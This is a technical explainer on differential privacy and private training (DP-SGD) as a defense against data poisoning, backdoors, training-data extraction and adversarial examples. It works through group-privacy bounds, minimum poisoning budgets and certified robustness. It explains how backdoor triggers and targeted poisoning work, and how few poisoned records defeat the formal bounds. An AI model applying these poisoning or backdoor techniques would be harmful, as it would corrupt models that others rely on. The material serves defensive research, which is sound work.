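# Differential privacy as a defense against poisoning, backdoors, data extraction and adversarial examples

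## Differential privacy, private training and four kinds of attack

A randomized method of analyzing data is differentially private when adding, removing or changing one record alters the probability of any outcome only by a bounded amount. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published this definition in 2006. It grew out of work on databases of personal information, such as hospital admissions records, where an analyst wants to release an average or a count without revealing much about any one patient. Researchers later applied the idea to machine learning, where the outcome is an entire trained model and the bound extends to everything the model goes on to do.

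Private training began as a way to protect the people in the data, but it also bears on security because several attacks on machine learning work through particular training records. An attacker may insert records that teach the model something harmful, or get the model to repeat records that its developer meant to keep confidential. Private training limits how much any single record can change the model, which may limit both kinds of attack. The protection depends on how tight that limit is and on what counts as a record, and it weakens quickly as the number of records involved grows.

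### The bound and how to read it

Let M be a randomized training method, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. Let S be any set of possible trained models: all the models that label a certain photograph "bird", say, or all those that complete a certain sentence with a certain phone number. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every such set,

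$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. If ε and δ were both zero, the method's output could not depend on its data, so a useful model must have at least one of them above zero.

Suppose that, without a certain record, training would produce a model that recites a particular phone number with probability one in a million. Ignoring δ, including the record at ε = 1 can raise that probability by a factor of at most e, to about 2.7 in a million. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, so the ceiling is roughly 0.3%. If an outcome already has a 1% chance without the record, the ceiling at ε = 1 is 2.7%. At ε = 8 the multiplication gives a figure above 100%, so the only limit comes from applying the inequality to the opposite outcome. The probability of that opposite outcome cannot shrink by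 more than a factor of 2,981, which still allows the original outcome a probability of about 99.97%. A large ε can therefore provide a meaningful limit for very rare outcomes, such as reciting a long random number that nobody would guess, but almost none for outcomes that were already moderately likely, as the misclassification of a photograph often is.

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) offers two other ways to interpret ε. One treats the attacker as running a statistical test to decide whether a given record was in the training data, a task known as membership inference. Differential privacy forces a trade-off between false alarms and misses. At ε = 1, an attacker with a 5% false alarm rate can detect a record that was in the data at most about 14% of the time. At ε = 8, the bound permits near-certain detection.

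The other reading comes from randomized response, a survey technique from 1965. The respondent to a sensitive yes-or-no question flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails gives an answer determined by a second flip. The true answer comes out three times in four, and ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Cyffers then considers a question with 3,790 possible answers, the number of available emoji. Getting the true answer three times in four now takes an ε of about 9.3, which many would call very weak privacy. Cyffers concludes that intuitions from simple cases tend to overstate the risk in complicated ones. This is reasonable, but less reassuring when the attacker wants one yes-or-no result, such as a particular misclassification. With only two possible answers and ε = 9.3, the true answer comes out about 99.99% of the time.

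The parameter δ is a small additive allowance for failure. In the worst case, a method could satisfy the definition and still expose each record outright with probability δ, which means δn exposures on average among n records. For this reason, *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) repeats the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n. The normally distributed noise of standard private training does not fail this way, because when the stated ε is broken, a somewhat larger ε still holds. The same guide calls ε ≤ 1 a strong guarantee and ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one for machine learning. Above 10, it advises developers not to rely on the formal guarantee alone. These tiers assume that one record holds everything a person contributed, and they were derived for anonymity, not for resistance to poisoning.

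The arguments below rely heavily on two further properties of differential privacy. The first is that later processing cannot weaken the guarantee. Once a private method has produced a model, anyone may publish its parameters, query it any number of times or run a newly invented attack on it, and the bound for the original records still holds, provided that nobody uses those records again. This is an advantage over defenses that developers tune against known attacks. The second property is composition, which means that the privacy budgets of several private computations on the same data add up. Adding the ε's and δ's always gives a valid bound on the total, though often a looser one than necessary.

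The bound also holds whatever the rest of the dataset contains. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) allows for an adversary who knows the training procedure, has the model's parameters and controls some or even all of the training data other than the record being protected.

### What counts as one record

These numbers can be interpreted only if we know the privacy unit, which is what counts as one record. The unit may be a single labeled image or everything that one person contributed. For text, researchers disagree about the unit, which could be a sentence, a document or all of a person's messages. In the simplest application of private training to a language model, the unit is one row of a training batch, which is a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). What the guarantee protects therefore depends on a technical setting, the length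 of the row.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters released in 2025, with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, state a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Their software packed short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three was typical, and repeated sequences count as separate units. The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 therefore applies to the effect of one sequence, not to that of a document, and still less to that of a fact that appears on many pages.

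Guarantees also vary in what they mean by datasets that "differ" in one record. Some compare datasets after adding or removing a record, others after replacing one record with another. A replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so at equal ε a guarantee against replacement is roughly twice as strong. An attacker makes replacements by altering existing records and additions by contributing new ones.

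What if several records change together? Group privacy gives the answer. Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, state the lemma as follows. If a method is (ε, δ)-differentially private and two datasets differ in at most k records, then

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

The formula follows from turning one dataset into the other by changing one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε and adds at most δ, and later changes also multiply the δ's already added. After k changes, the main factor is e^(kε) and the δ's add up to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), which equals the last term of the formula.

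Both terms grow exponentially in k. Ponomareva and colleagues use a slightly looser version of the lemma to convert a guarantee for single examples into one for people. If each person contributes up to 20 examples, a guarantee of ε = 2 with an extremely small δ of 10⁻²⁴ per example becomes ε = 40 with δ of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per person. An ε of 40 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, so the formal guarantee gives the person practically no protection. A developer who wants to protect people does better to make the person the unit of privacy from the start.

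### One step of private training

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a batch of records and computes a gradient, a vector that describes how the model's error on those records would change with each parameter. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This procedure does not limit how much one unusual record can contribute to the gradient.

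The standard method for private training is still DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), developed by Abadi and colleagues. They adapted earlier algorithms, which intervene during training, to work on deep networks. They chose not to add noise to the finished model because in general nobody has a useful, tight description of how a trained network's final parameters depend on one record. The noise would therefore have to be large enough for the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the model.

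One step goes like this. Each of the N training records enters the batch independently with some small probability q, so that the batch holds about L = qN records. For each record i in the batch the program computes a separate gradient gᵢ and clips it:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max\left(1,\;\lVert g_i\rVert / C\right)},$$

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length and C is a limit that the developer chose beforehand. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 passes through unchanged, and a gradient of length 50 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction. The program then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise, divides by the expected batch size and updates the parameters θ:

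$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

Here η is the step size. The noise for each parameter is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier. Finally, a routine called the privacy accountant adds the step's privacy loss to the total from earlier steps.

Clipping is the step that limits a record's influence, because it caps the length of the record's direct contribution to the sum at C, whatever the record contains. Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, for stability, but usually after averaging, when one very large gradient may already have set the direction of the average.

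Clipping alone, however, does not give differential privacy. Someone who knew all the other records and saw the exact sum could subtract them and recover what the last record contributed. Noise is needed to make the guarantee provable. Van Dijk and Nguyen (2023), in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy*, explain why both are needed. Clipping limits how much one record can change the sum, and noise then makes it hard for an observer to tell whether the record was included. The observer's task is no easier than guessing whether a single number came from a bell curve centered on 0 or one centered on 1, each with standard deviation σ. Without clipping, the two centers could be any distance apart, so no fixed amount of noise would always hide the difference. Noise without clipping therefore gives no guarantee in general, and a model trained with clipping alone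 has no privacy budget to report, even if it resists some attacks.

The noise also protects against an indirect effect that clipping does not limit. A record that changes the model at step 1 also changes the parameters at which the program computes every later gradient, including those of other people's records, and small early differences could in principle grow. The privacy proof does not need to treat this effect separately, because the parameters at each step depend on the earlier data only through sums that already contain noise, and later processing cannot weaken the guarantee for those sums.

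The privacy guarantee for a full training run comes from adding up the privacy loss of each step, and the total that can be certified depends heavily on the proof technique. A record that enters only a small share of batches leaks nothing in the others, which lowers the privacy loss per step. Abadi and colleagues also devised the moments accountant, a tighter way of adding up these losses. In their example, each batch holds 1% of the data, the noise multiplier is 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and training takes 10,000 steps. The best general theorem available before had certified ε ≈ 9.34, while the moments accountant certified ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training run. A reported ε is therefore an upper limit on a record's effect, which may be much smaller. For the same reason, an attack's failure against a model with a large ε does not show that the guarantee stopped it.

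Sinha and colleagues trained VaultGemma for 100,000 steps, with an expected batch of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.61. That multiplier is low. Along the direction of one record's gradient, the typical noise is smaller than the largest contribution the record can make, so much of the protection must come from sampling. If training used all 13 trillion tokens of the dataset, a given sequence would appear in about one batch in 25,000.

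### Poisoning, backdoors, data extraction and adversarial examples

The names of attacks vary from paper to paper. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a standard vocabulary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. It sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, the stage at which the attacker acts and what the attacker controls.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes training data to alter what the model learns. The attacker controls some of the records, sometimes including their labels, and need not interact with the model once it is in use. Some attacks aim to do general damage. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes one against the email filter SpamBayes, in which the attacker sends spam stuffed with words from ordinary correspondence. The filter trains on those messages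 as examples of spam and then gives legitimate mail higher spam scores. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get one or a few inputs wrong and otherwise behave normally. Oprea and Jagielski study a very simple version, in which the attacker picks one test image and adds five copies of it to the training data with the wrong label.

A backdoor is behavior that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to an image classifier's training pictures of green cars so that the model learns to call them birds. When the attacker later adds the same mark to any picture of a green car, the model answers "bird". This attacker must alter both the training data and the inputs at the time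 of use, which is why Vassilev and colleagues single out backdoors. But Avent and colleagues also describe backdoors in which the trigger is a natural feature, so that the model takes every green car for a bird and nobody has to alter the picture. They treat "targeted attack" and "backdoor attack" as the same thing, while the American vocabulary distinguishes them. The distinction is useful because a trigger lets the attacker reuse the attack and choose when to do so.

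The usual measure for backdoors and for poisoning with a specific goal is the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. A low rate helps the defender only if the model still works. Private training usually reduces accuracy, and a less accurate model may get the attacker's chosen input wrong even without an attack. Oprea and Jagielski point out that once the model has misclassified an input, it does not matter whether poisoning or privacy caused the error.

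Data extraction means getting a model to output text or other records from its training data. The attacker usually controls no training data and only queries the finished model, though someone who holds the parameters can search more thoroughly. A common test, which Sinha and colleagues also use, gives the model the first 50 tokens of a real training passage and checks whether the next 50 tokens it generates match the original, either exactly or within a 10% edit distance. The memorization rate is the share of tested passages that the model completes this way. Extraction is harder than membership inference, where the attacker already has the record and only wants to know whether it was in the training data.

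Poisoning, backdoor and extraction attacks all depend on how particular training records affect the model, and differential privacy bounds that effect. The attacker writes the records in poisoning and backdoor attacks, and tries to read them in extraction. The bound compares the model trained with the records to the model trained without them, and the same inequality applies whether they belong to an attacker or a victim. It weakens as the number of records, k, grows. Someone whose secret appears once in the data gets the bound for k = 1, whereas a poisoner will insert as many records as circumstances allow, so the bound on poisoning is weaker.

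In an adversarial example attack, the attacker leaves training alone and slightly alters an input at the time of use so that the trained model gets it wrong. For images, this typically means changing the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. An attacker who has the model's parameters can use an optimization procedure to search for the change that raises the error most. Avent and colleagues report that such attacks can frequently reduce an ordinarily trained image classifier to zero accuracy on standard tests. The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ in a training record, and this attack changes no training records, so private training guarantees nothing about altered inputs. Any protection would have to come from a side effect of the training or from applying the mathematics of differential privacy to the input itself.

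Vassilev and colleagues use the term model extraction for copying a model by collecting its answers. Differential privacy is not aimed at this attack either, because an attacker can reproduce a model's general behavior without learning any single training record.

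## Proofs that limit what a few poisoned records can do

Differential privacy bounds how much changing k records can alter the probability of any outcome, so it also bounds how much an attacker can gain by poisoning k records. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) derived this bound for an attacker with a definite goal. Their attacker knows the entire training set, the learning algorithm and the distribution of its noise, but not the random numbers it will draw. The attacker may alter, add or delete up to k records. The proof relies only on differential privacy, so it covers every attack that fits this description.

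### A minimum number of records

Ma and colleagues describe the attacker's goal with a cost function C, which assigns a number to every model that training could produce, with lower numbers being better for the attacker. An attacker who wants a model to give certain patients the wrong diagnosis might use the model's average error measured against the wrong diagnoses the attacker wants. Training is random, so the attacker tries to lower the expected cost, J(D) = E[C(M(D))], where D is the training set and M is the private training method.

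Suppose that C is never negative, that δ = 0, and that the attacker changes a single record, which turns D into D̃. Pick any threshold a and consider all the models whose cost exceeds a. The definition of differential privacy applies to this set of models as it does to any other:

$$\Pr[C(M(D))>a]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[C(M(\tilde D))>a].$$

The expected value of a non-negative quantity equals the integral, over all thresholds, of the probability that the quantity exceeds the threshold. Integrating both sides therefore gives

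$$J(D)=\int_0^\infty \Pr[C(M(D))>a]\,da\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\int_0^\infty \Pr[C(M(\tilde D))>a]\,da=e^{\varepsilon}J(\tilde D).$$

One changed record can thus cut the expected cost by a factor of at most e^ε. An attacker who changes k records takes k such steps, one after another, so

$$J(\tilde D)\;\ge\; e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D).$$

To cut the cost by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least (1/ε) ln τ records, since e^(kε) must be at least τ. A hundredfold cut (ln 100 ≈ 4.605) therefore requires, rounding up to whole records, at least 3 changes at ε = 2, 5 at ε = 1 and 47 at ε = 0.1.

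How reassuring these numbers are depends on the cost function. Let C equal 1 for a model that does not do what the attacker wants and 0 for one that does, so that J is the probability that the attack fails. If failure was certain before the attack, cutting J a hundredfold means the attack succeeds 99% of the time. An attacker who accepts a 50% chance of success needs only τ = 2. The minimum is then 7 records at ε = 0.1 and 1 record at ε = 1, and the latter is trivial because any poisoning attack needs at least one record.

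Ma and colleagues also prove a version for costs that are never positive, which is more useful when the attack was very unlikely to succeed to begin with. Let C equal −1 when the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. Changing k records can then multiply the probability of success by at most e^(kε). Raising that probability from one in a million to 1% means multiplying it by 10,000, which takes at least 5 records at ε = 2, 10 at ε = 1 and 93 at ε = 0.1.

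Both versions concern averages over the randomness of training. A developer usually trains a large model once, so a proof that an attack succeeds with probability at most 1% still leaves up to a 1% chance that the attack succeeds on that model.

### Why δ weakens the theorem

Private training with normally distributed noise always has a δ above zero, and this changes the result in kind as well as in degree. The inequality for each threshold gains an extra δ on the right-hand side. If thresholds could run to infinity, these extra terms would add up to infinity too, so Ma and colleagues assume that the cost never exceeds some maximum C̄. The extra terms then contribute at most C̄δ for each changed record, and after k records the bound becomes

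$$J(\tilde D)\;\ge\;\max\left\{e^{-k\varepsilon}\left(J(D)+\frac{\bar C\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)-\frac{\bar C\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},\;0\right\}.$$

When δ = 0, the lower bound shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero, so no number of poisoned records can make an attack certain to succeed if it had any chance of failing before. When δ is positive, the formula subtracts a fixed amount from a shrinking one, so the bound reaches zero at some finite k, and from there on the theorem no longer rules out an attack that always works.

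Google states limits of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for VaultGemma, where one record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. With these values, the group privacy lemma gives the following upper bounds on the probability of an outcome that the attacker wants.

| Changed records | If the outcome never occurs without the attack | If it occurs once in a million runs without the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
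| 5 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2% |
| 7 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | above 100% |
| 10 | 0.8% | above 100% |
| 12 | 46% | above 100% |
| 13 | above 100% | above 100% |

The ceiling for an outcome that never occurs on clean data is about 0.46 at 12 records. At 13 the formula gives about 3.4, which is no limit on a probability. Thirteen sequences hold about 13,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, and the training set runs to trillions. If the outcome was possible all along, even at one in a million, the ceiling passes 100% at 7 records. (Applying the inequality to the opposite outcome still gives a limit in that case, but one that is less than a millionth below 100%.)

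An empty bound means only that the pair (ε, δ) is compatible with a successful attack on some training method, perhaps one contrived to be as bad as the definition permits. It does not show that an attack works against the method the developer used, such as DP-SGD, where the attacker still has to find records that push the model in the right direction.

Ma and colleagues searched for such records with gradient-based attacks on private logistic regression and ridge regression. Their attacks did better as they poisoned more records, as expected from the theorem, but the attack costs they reached stayed above the theoretical minimum. They suggest that the minimum may be too pessimistic because it ignores how the particular learner works, or that their attacks may not have been good enough. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a defender should not assume that the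 minimum is too pessimistic.

### What the theorem compares

The theorem compares a private model trained on poisoned data with one trained on clean data. A developer deciding whether to adopt private training wants to know how a private model and an ordinary one would fare under the same attack, but the theorem doesn't cover ordinary models.

Suppose an ordinary training method would get a particular X-ray wrong in 2% of training runs, and a private method would get it wrong in 30% because the noise hides the rare feature that matters. At ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that three poisoned records can raise the private method's error rate only slightly, to at most 30% × e^0.3, or about 40%. To get that guarantee, the developer has accepted a fifteenfold increase in errors on clean data. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often three poisoned records would make the ordinary model get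 the X-ray wrong, and the theorem gives no figure for that.

### Tighter accounting for groups of records

Much of the weakness in the table comes from summarizing a training run in two numbers, ε and δ, and then chaining those numbers k times. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) keep more of the information by replacing ε and δ with a trade-off function f. They build on the interpretation of differential privacy as a limit on how well statistical tests can tell two datasets apart. For every false alarm rate α, f(α) is the lowest miss rate that any test could achieve.

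The same curve limits how often poisoning can succeed. Whether the model does what the attacker wants can serve as a test for whether someone poisoned the data. The test's false alarm rate α is the probability that the model would have behaved that way on clean data, and its detection rate is the probability that the attack succeeds. The privacy guarantee caps the detection rate of any test with false alarm rate α at 1 − f(α), so no attack can succeed with a higher probability than that. An (ε, δ) guarantee gives the ceiling e^ε·α + δ. A training method satisfies many such pairs at once, with a smaller δ for each larger ε, and the full curve combines all of them.

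The curve takes a simple form when telling the two datasets apart is as hard as telling a bell curve centered on 0 from one centered on μ, each with standard deviation 1. Dong and colleagues call this Gaussian differential privacy. They also prove that the combined guarantee of many small private steps approaches this form, which is why it describes long training runs well. For groups, as *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) notes, the guarantee weakens linearly: k changed records turn μ into kμ. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the ceiling on the attacker's success is

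$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+k\mu\right).$$

Consider a method with μ = 0.5. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the matching ε is about 3.1. For an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance on clean data, the group lemma with this pair gives a ceiling above 100% at five changed records. The Gaussian formula gives 1.2% at five, and at ten it gives about 60%. The training run and the attacker are the same in both calculations, and only the bookkeeping differs. (A careful user of the group lemma would try other pairs. The best one brings the ceiling at five records down to about 5%, still more than four times the Gaussian figure.)

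Because DP-SGD draws its batches at random, it allows a tighter bound than the group lemma, which ignores how the k poisoned records are spread over training. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) gives a procedure that accounts for this spread. Records enter batches independently, so the number of the k records present at any step follows a binomial distribution and is usually zero. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) briefly describes the underlying idea that, at each step, the group can shift the noisy sum by at most one clipping length per member in the batch. The accountant computes the privacy loss for this random shift at each step, then combines the losses across steps.

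The group lemma does not account for the fact that, under VaultGemma's settings, poisoned records would almost never have influenced the same training step. If training used the full dataset, a given sequence entered only about four batches in the whole run. With 13 poisoned sequences, the chance that any batch contained two of them was about 1%. Finding a new ceiling for 13 records would take a full calculation, but these figures suggest that the 13 in the table reflects the lemma's limitations more than the model's vulnerability to poisoning.

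To get a usable δ for a group from the lemma, an accountant has to start from an extremely small δ for one record, and numerical errors become a problem at such small values. Ganesh's procedure avoids this by computing the group guarantee directly at the δ the developer wants.

The bound is still somewhat loose, because standard accounting covers every intermediate version of the model, while a poisoner usually cares only about the last one. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* gives an example of 128 steps at noise multiplier 1 in which analyzing only the final parameters lowers the certified ε from 0.806 to 0.291. The example requires linear loss functions, and hiding the intermediate versions brings no guaranteed improvement for neural network loss functions in general.

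### Certificates for single predictions

The theorem of Ma and colleagues limits the effect of poisoning on average, but someone who relies on one diagnosis wants to know whether poisoning could have changed it. A certificate is a proof that a particular prediction cannot change under any attack up to a stated size. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) introduced such certificates for arbitrary data poisoning under the name "pointwise". Most earlier defenses addressed attacks meant to lower a classifier's overall accuracy.

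With differential privacy, the procedure trains many private models on the same data, each with fresh noise, and uses their most common label for an input as the prediction. Suppose 98% of the models label an image "cat" and at most 1% give it any particular other label, with ε = 1 and δ = 0. Three changed records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e³, or about 20. The share of models that do not choose "cat" can therefore rise from 2% to about 40%. That leaves "cat" with at least about 60%, while no other label can exceed about 20%, so the prediction stays the same. With four changed records, another label could reach 55% and the guaranteed share for "cat" drops to about 2%, so the certificate for this image covers only up to three changed records.

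The developer can compute this certificate without a clean copy of the data. The privacy inequality holds in both directions, so the developer can train on data that may already contain poison and count the votes. If the certificate covers three records and the attacker changed no more than three, the clean data would have produced the same answer. The developer still needs to estimate how many records an attacker could have changed, because that number cannot be derived from the mathematics.

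The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, not to any single model. In the example, 2% of the models disagree with the majority even without an attack. Training thousands of models is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. The votes are also only a sample of all possible training runs. If 1,000 models all agree and the developer accepts a 0.1% risk of error, the developer can conclude only that at least 99.3% of possible runs would agree, which limits the size of the certificate. The privacy losses of a thousand models trained on the same records add up, so a service that answers by vote may resist poisoning well but offer little formal protection against data extraction.

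Better group accounting gives larger certificates. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, analyzed the sampling and noise of DP-SGD for groups and reported certificates more than twice as large as earlier ones. But their analysis wrongly assumed that changing a group of records could shift the sum of clipped gradients by at most one clipping length. Each record can contribute a full clipping length, so k records in the same batch can shift the sum by k clipping lengths. A correction from May 2026 divides the effective noise by the group size, which shrinks the certificates. No test against known attacks would have exposed the error, because an invalid certificate looks the same as a valid one.

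### Certificates that also cover a trigger

A backdoor attacker alters the test input as well as the training data, and private training gives no guarantee against changes to the test input, so a certificate against backdoors must cover both changes. The method that corrected the group analysis in 2026 also adds random noise to the test input, a technique researchers first used for certificates against adversarial examples. It treats training and prediction as one randomized procedure, in which the attacker may change both the training data and the test image, and computes a single privacy curve for the whole procedure.

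For the training data, the method considers every way to split the changed records into additions and removals, because the two affect the curve differently. R changes give R + 1 cases, and the certificate must hold in all of them. Checking each case separately and taking the worst gives larger certificates than using a single curve that covers them all. For the test image, the attacker's power depends on the trigger's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) relative to the noise.

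The experiments used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of ten kinds of object). Private training started from ResNet-18, an image classifier already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, and ran for eight passes over the data with a noise multiplier of 3 and batches of 128 images. At such settings DP-SGD behaves almost like Gaussian differential privacy, so a reader can estimate the certified sizes by hand. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each changed record contributes a μ of about 0.05. If 99% of models agree on a label and at most 1% favor any other, the certificate covers just under 50 changed images, or about 0.1% of the training set. If only 90% agree and another label gets the remaining 10%, it covers about 26. Longer training weakens the certificate, which covers about 35 images in the 99% case after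 fifteen passes.

A trigger uses up part of the same allowance. The two shifts combine like the sides of a right triangle, so that for k changed records, a trigger of length r and test noise with standard deviation s, the total is

$$\sqrt{(k\mu)^2+(r/s)^2}.$$

With 99% agreement, the total must stay below about 2.33. A trigger as long as one standard deviation of the noise leaves room for about 44 changed training images, and one twice as long leaves room for about 25. At two and a half standard deviations, no certificate is possible even if the attacker changed no training data. More test noise would help, but it makes images harder to recognize, so fewer models agree. This lowers certified accuracy, the measure that matters in the end, which is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a certificate of the required size.

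These triggers are small. In one set of MNIST experiments, the certificates covered changes to the test image of length 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a three-by-three block of black pixels white is a change of length 3. People usually picture a backdoor trigger as a sticker-like patch of this kind, which is far outside the certified range. A certificate also covers only the data in the private training run. Someone who had poisoned ImageNet could have placed a backdoor in the starting model, and the proof would not apply to it.

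Methods other than differential privacy can also provide such certificates, and sometimes better ones. Deep partition aggregation splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. A poisoned record can affect only the model whose part contains it, so with 100 parts and a unanimous vote, changing 49 records cannot overturn the result. This certificate is about the same size as the DP-SGD one above, and it requires training 100 models but no added noise.

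In differential privacy terms, splitting the training data into N parts and training on one picked at random has ε = 0 and δ = R/N for R changed records. A δ of 1/100 for one record would be a terrible privacy guarantee, but it is quite useful against poisoning because δ grows only in proportion to R.

The newest certificates against backdoors randomize the training data. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each model on a small random sample of the training set and add noise to the images, the labels or both. Most samples contain few poisoned images, and the noise blurs those that remain. The training algorithm need not be private, although Rose and Oprea use measures of distance between probability distributions that are closely related to (ε, δ). They trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

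On the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, the reported certified accuracy is more than 45% when an attacker may change 2% of the training images and also add a trigger. The best-known earlier method, which adds noise to the whole training set without sampling, gave no useful guarantee when the attacker could change more than 0.5%. This is progress, but 45% is low for a task with two answers, because a program that always answers "one" is right about half the time and poisoning cannot change its answer.

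Each change must also be small, with a length of at most 1 for both training and test images, and the attacker may not alter labels in this experiment. DP-SGD certificates let the attacker replace a training record with anything, so the 2% here and the 0.1% for CIFAR-10 measure different things. The advantage of assuming small changes shrinks quickly as the permitted length grows. In experiments on MNIST without a trigger, Rose and Oprea found that once the attacker could alter each training image by a length of 2, their certificates were barely larger than those from random sampling alone, which allow arbitrary changes.

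## Proofs that private and robust statistics are related

At the privacy budgets that developers usually choose, the bound for arbitrary learners stops being useful after a few poisoned records. Theorists have proved more about simpler tasks, such as estimating the average of a population from a sample. Statisticians have studied how to do this with partly bad data since the 1960s, in a field called robust estimation. Some of its methods can be made private, and some private methods are automatically robust.

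In the standard contamination model, an adversary inspects all n independent records drawn from some distribution and replaces up to a fraction η of them with arbitrary values. An estimator is robust if its answer is still close to the true value. The average is not robust, because a single enormous value can move it any distance. The median is robust, because even if an adversary replaces 100 of 10,000 records, the new median still lies between the 49th and 51st percentiles of the original data.

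Real poisoners rarely see the whole dataset, but that may not weaken them much. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) studied the task of deciding which of two known distributions produced a sample. They found that an adversary who sees the whole dataset is about as hard to withstand as one who sees none of it but controls a slightly larger share.

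### Testing the data before answering

*Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) was the first paper to build private estimators from robust ones. Robust estimators are a promising starting point because one record barely changes the estimate on typical data, so a little noise should hide that record. But privacy must also hold on unusual data, where one record can change the estimate a lot. For example, the median of 5,001 zeros and 5,000 ones is 0, but changing a single 0 to 1 makes the median 1.

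Their solution, Propose-Test-Release, proposes a limit on how far one record can move the estimate, then tests privately whether the actual data satisfy that limit with a margin. It releases a noisy estimate only if the test passes. To estimate the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles), the algorithm divides the possible values into bins. With n = 10,000 records, the top of each bin is about 11% above the bottom. The algorithm counts how many records would have to change to move the range out of its bin, then adds noise to the count. The test passes only if the noisy count exceeds (ln n)² + 1, or about 86. If it fails, the algorithm repeats the test once with shifted bins, in case the value was near the edge of a bin. Well-behaved data seldom fail both tests.

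Chaudhuri and Hsu (2012), in *Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation*, proved that any private estimator that is accurate for a wide class of distributions must have a larger error when the quantity it estimates is less robust, meaning more sensitive to outliers. For the mean of values between 0 and a, this part of the error grows in proportion to a, even when most of the values are close together.

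### Why very reliable private estimators are robust

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, gave a short argument in the other direction. Suppose that a private estimator gives an unacceptable answer on clean data with probability β. By group privacy, once an adversary has changed ηn records,

$$\Pr[\text{failure}]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon\eta n}\,(\beta+\eta n\,\delta).$$

With n = 10,000, ε = 1 and η = 1%, the adversary changes 100 records and the factor is e^100, about 2.7 × 10^43. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for an estimator that fails once in a million times on clean data. An estimator with β = 10⁻⁵⁰ and δ = 0 fails less than once in three million times under attack.

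Even a very simple method can be this reliable. Suppose that every record is a number between 0 and 1, and that the method publishes their average plus noise from a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially. For ε = 1 the noise needs a scale of 1/n, or 0.0001, so it exceeds 0.02 with probability e⁻²⁰⁰. By the formula, an adversary who changes 100 records can raise the probability of an error above 0.02 to at most e¹⁰⁰ × e⁻²⁰⁰ = e⁻¹⁰⁰. A direct calculation gives the same bound. The 100 records can move the average by at most 0.01, so the noise must add more than 0.01 to push the error above 0.02, and the probability of that is at most e⁻¹⁰⁰. If the user needs an error below 0.01, the formula guarantees nothing, which is correct because the changed records alone can move the average by 0.01.

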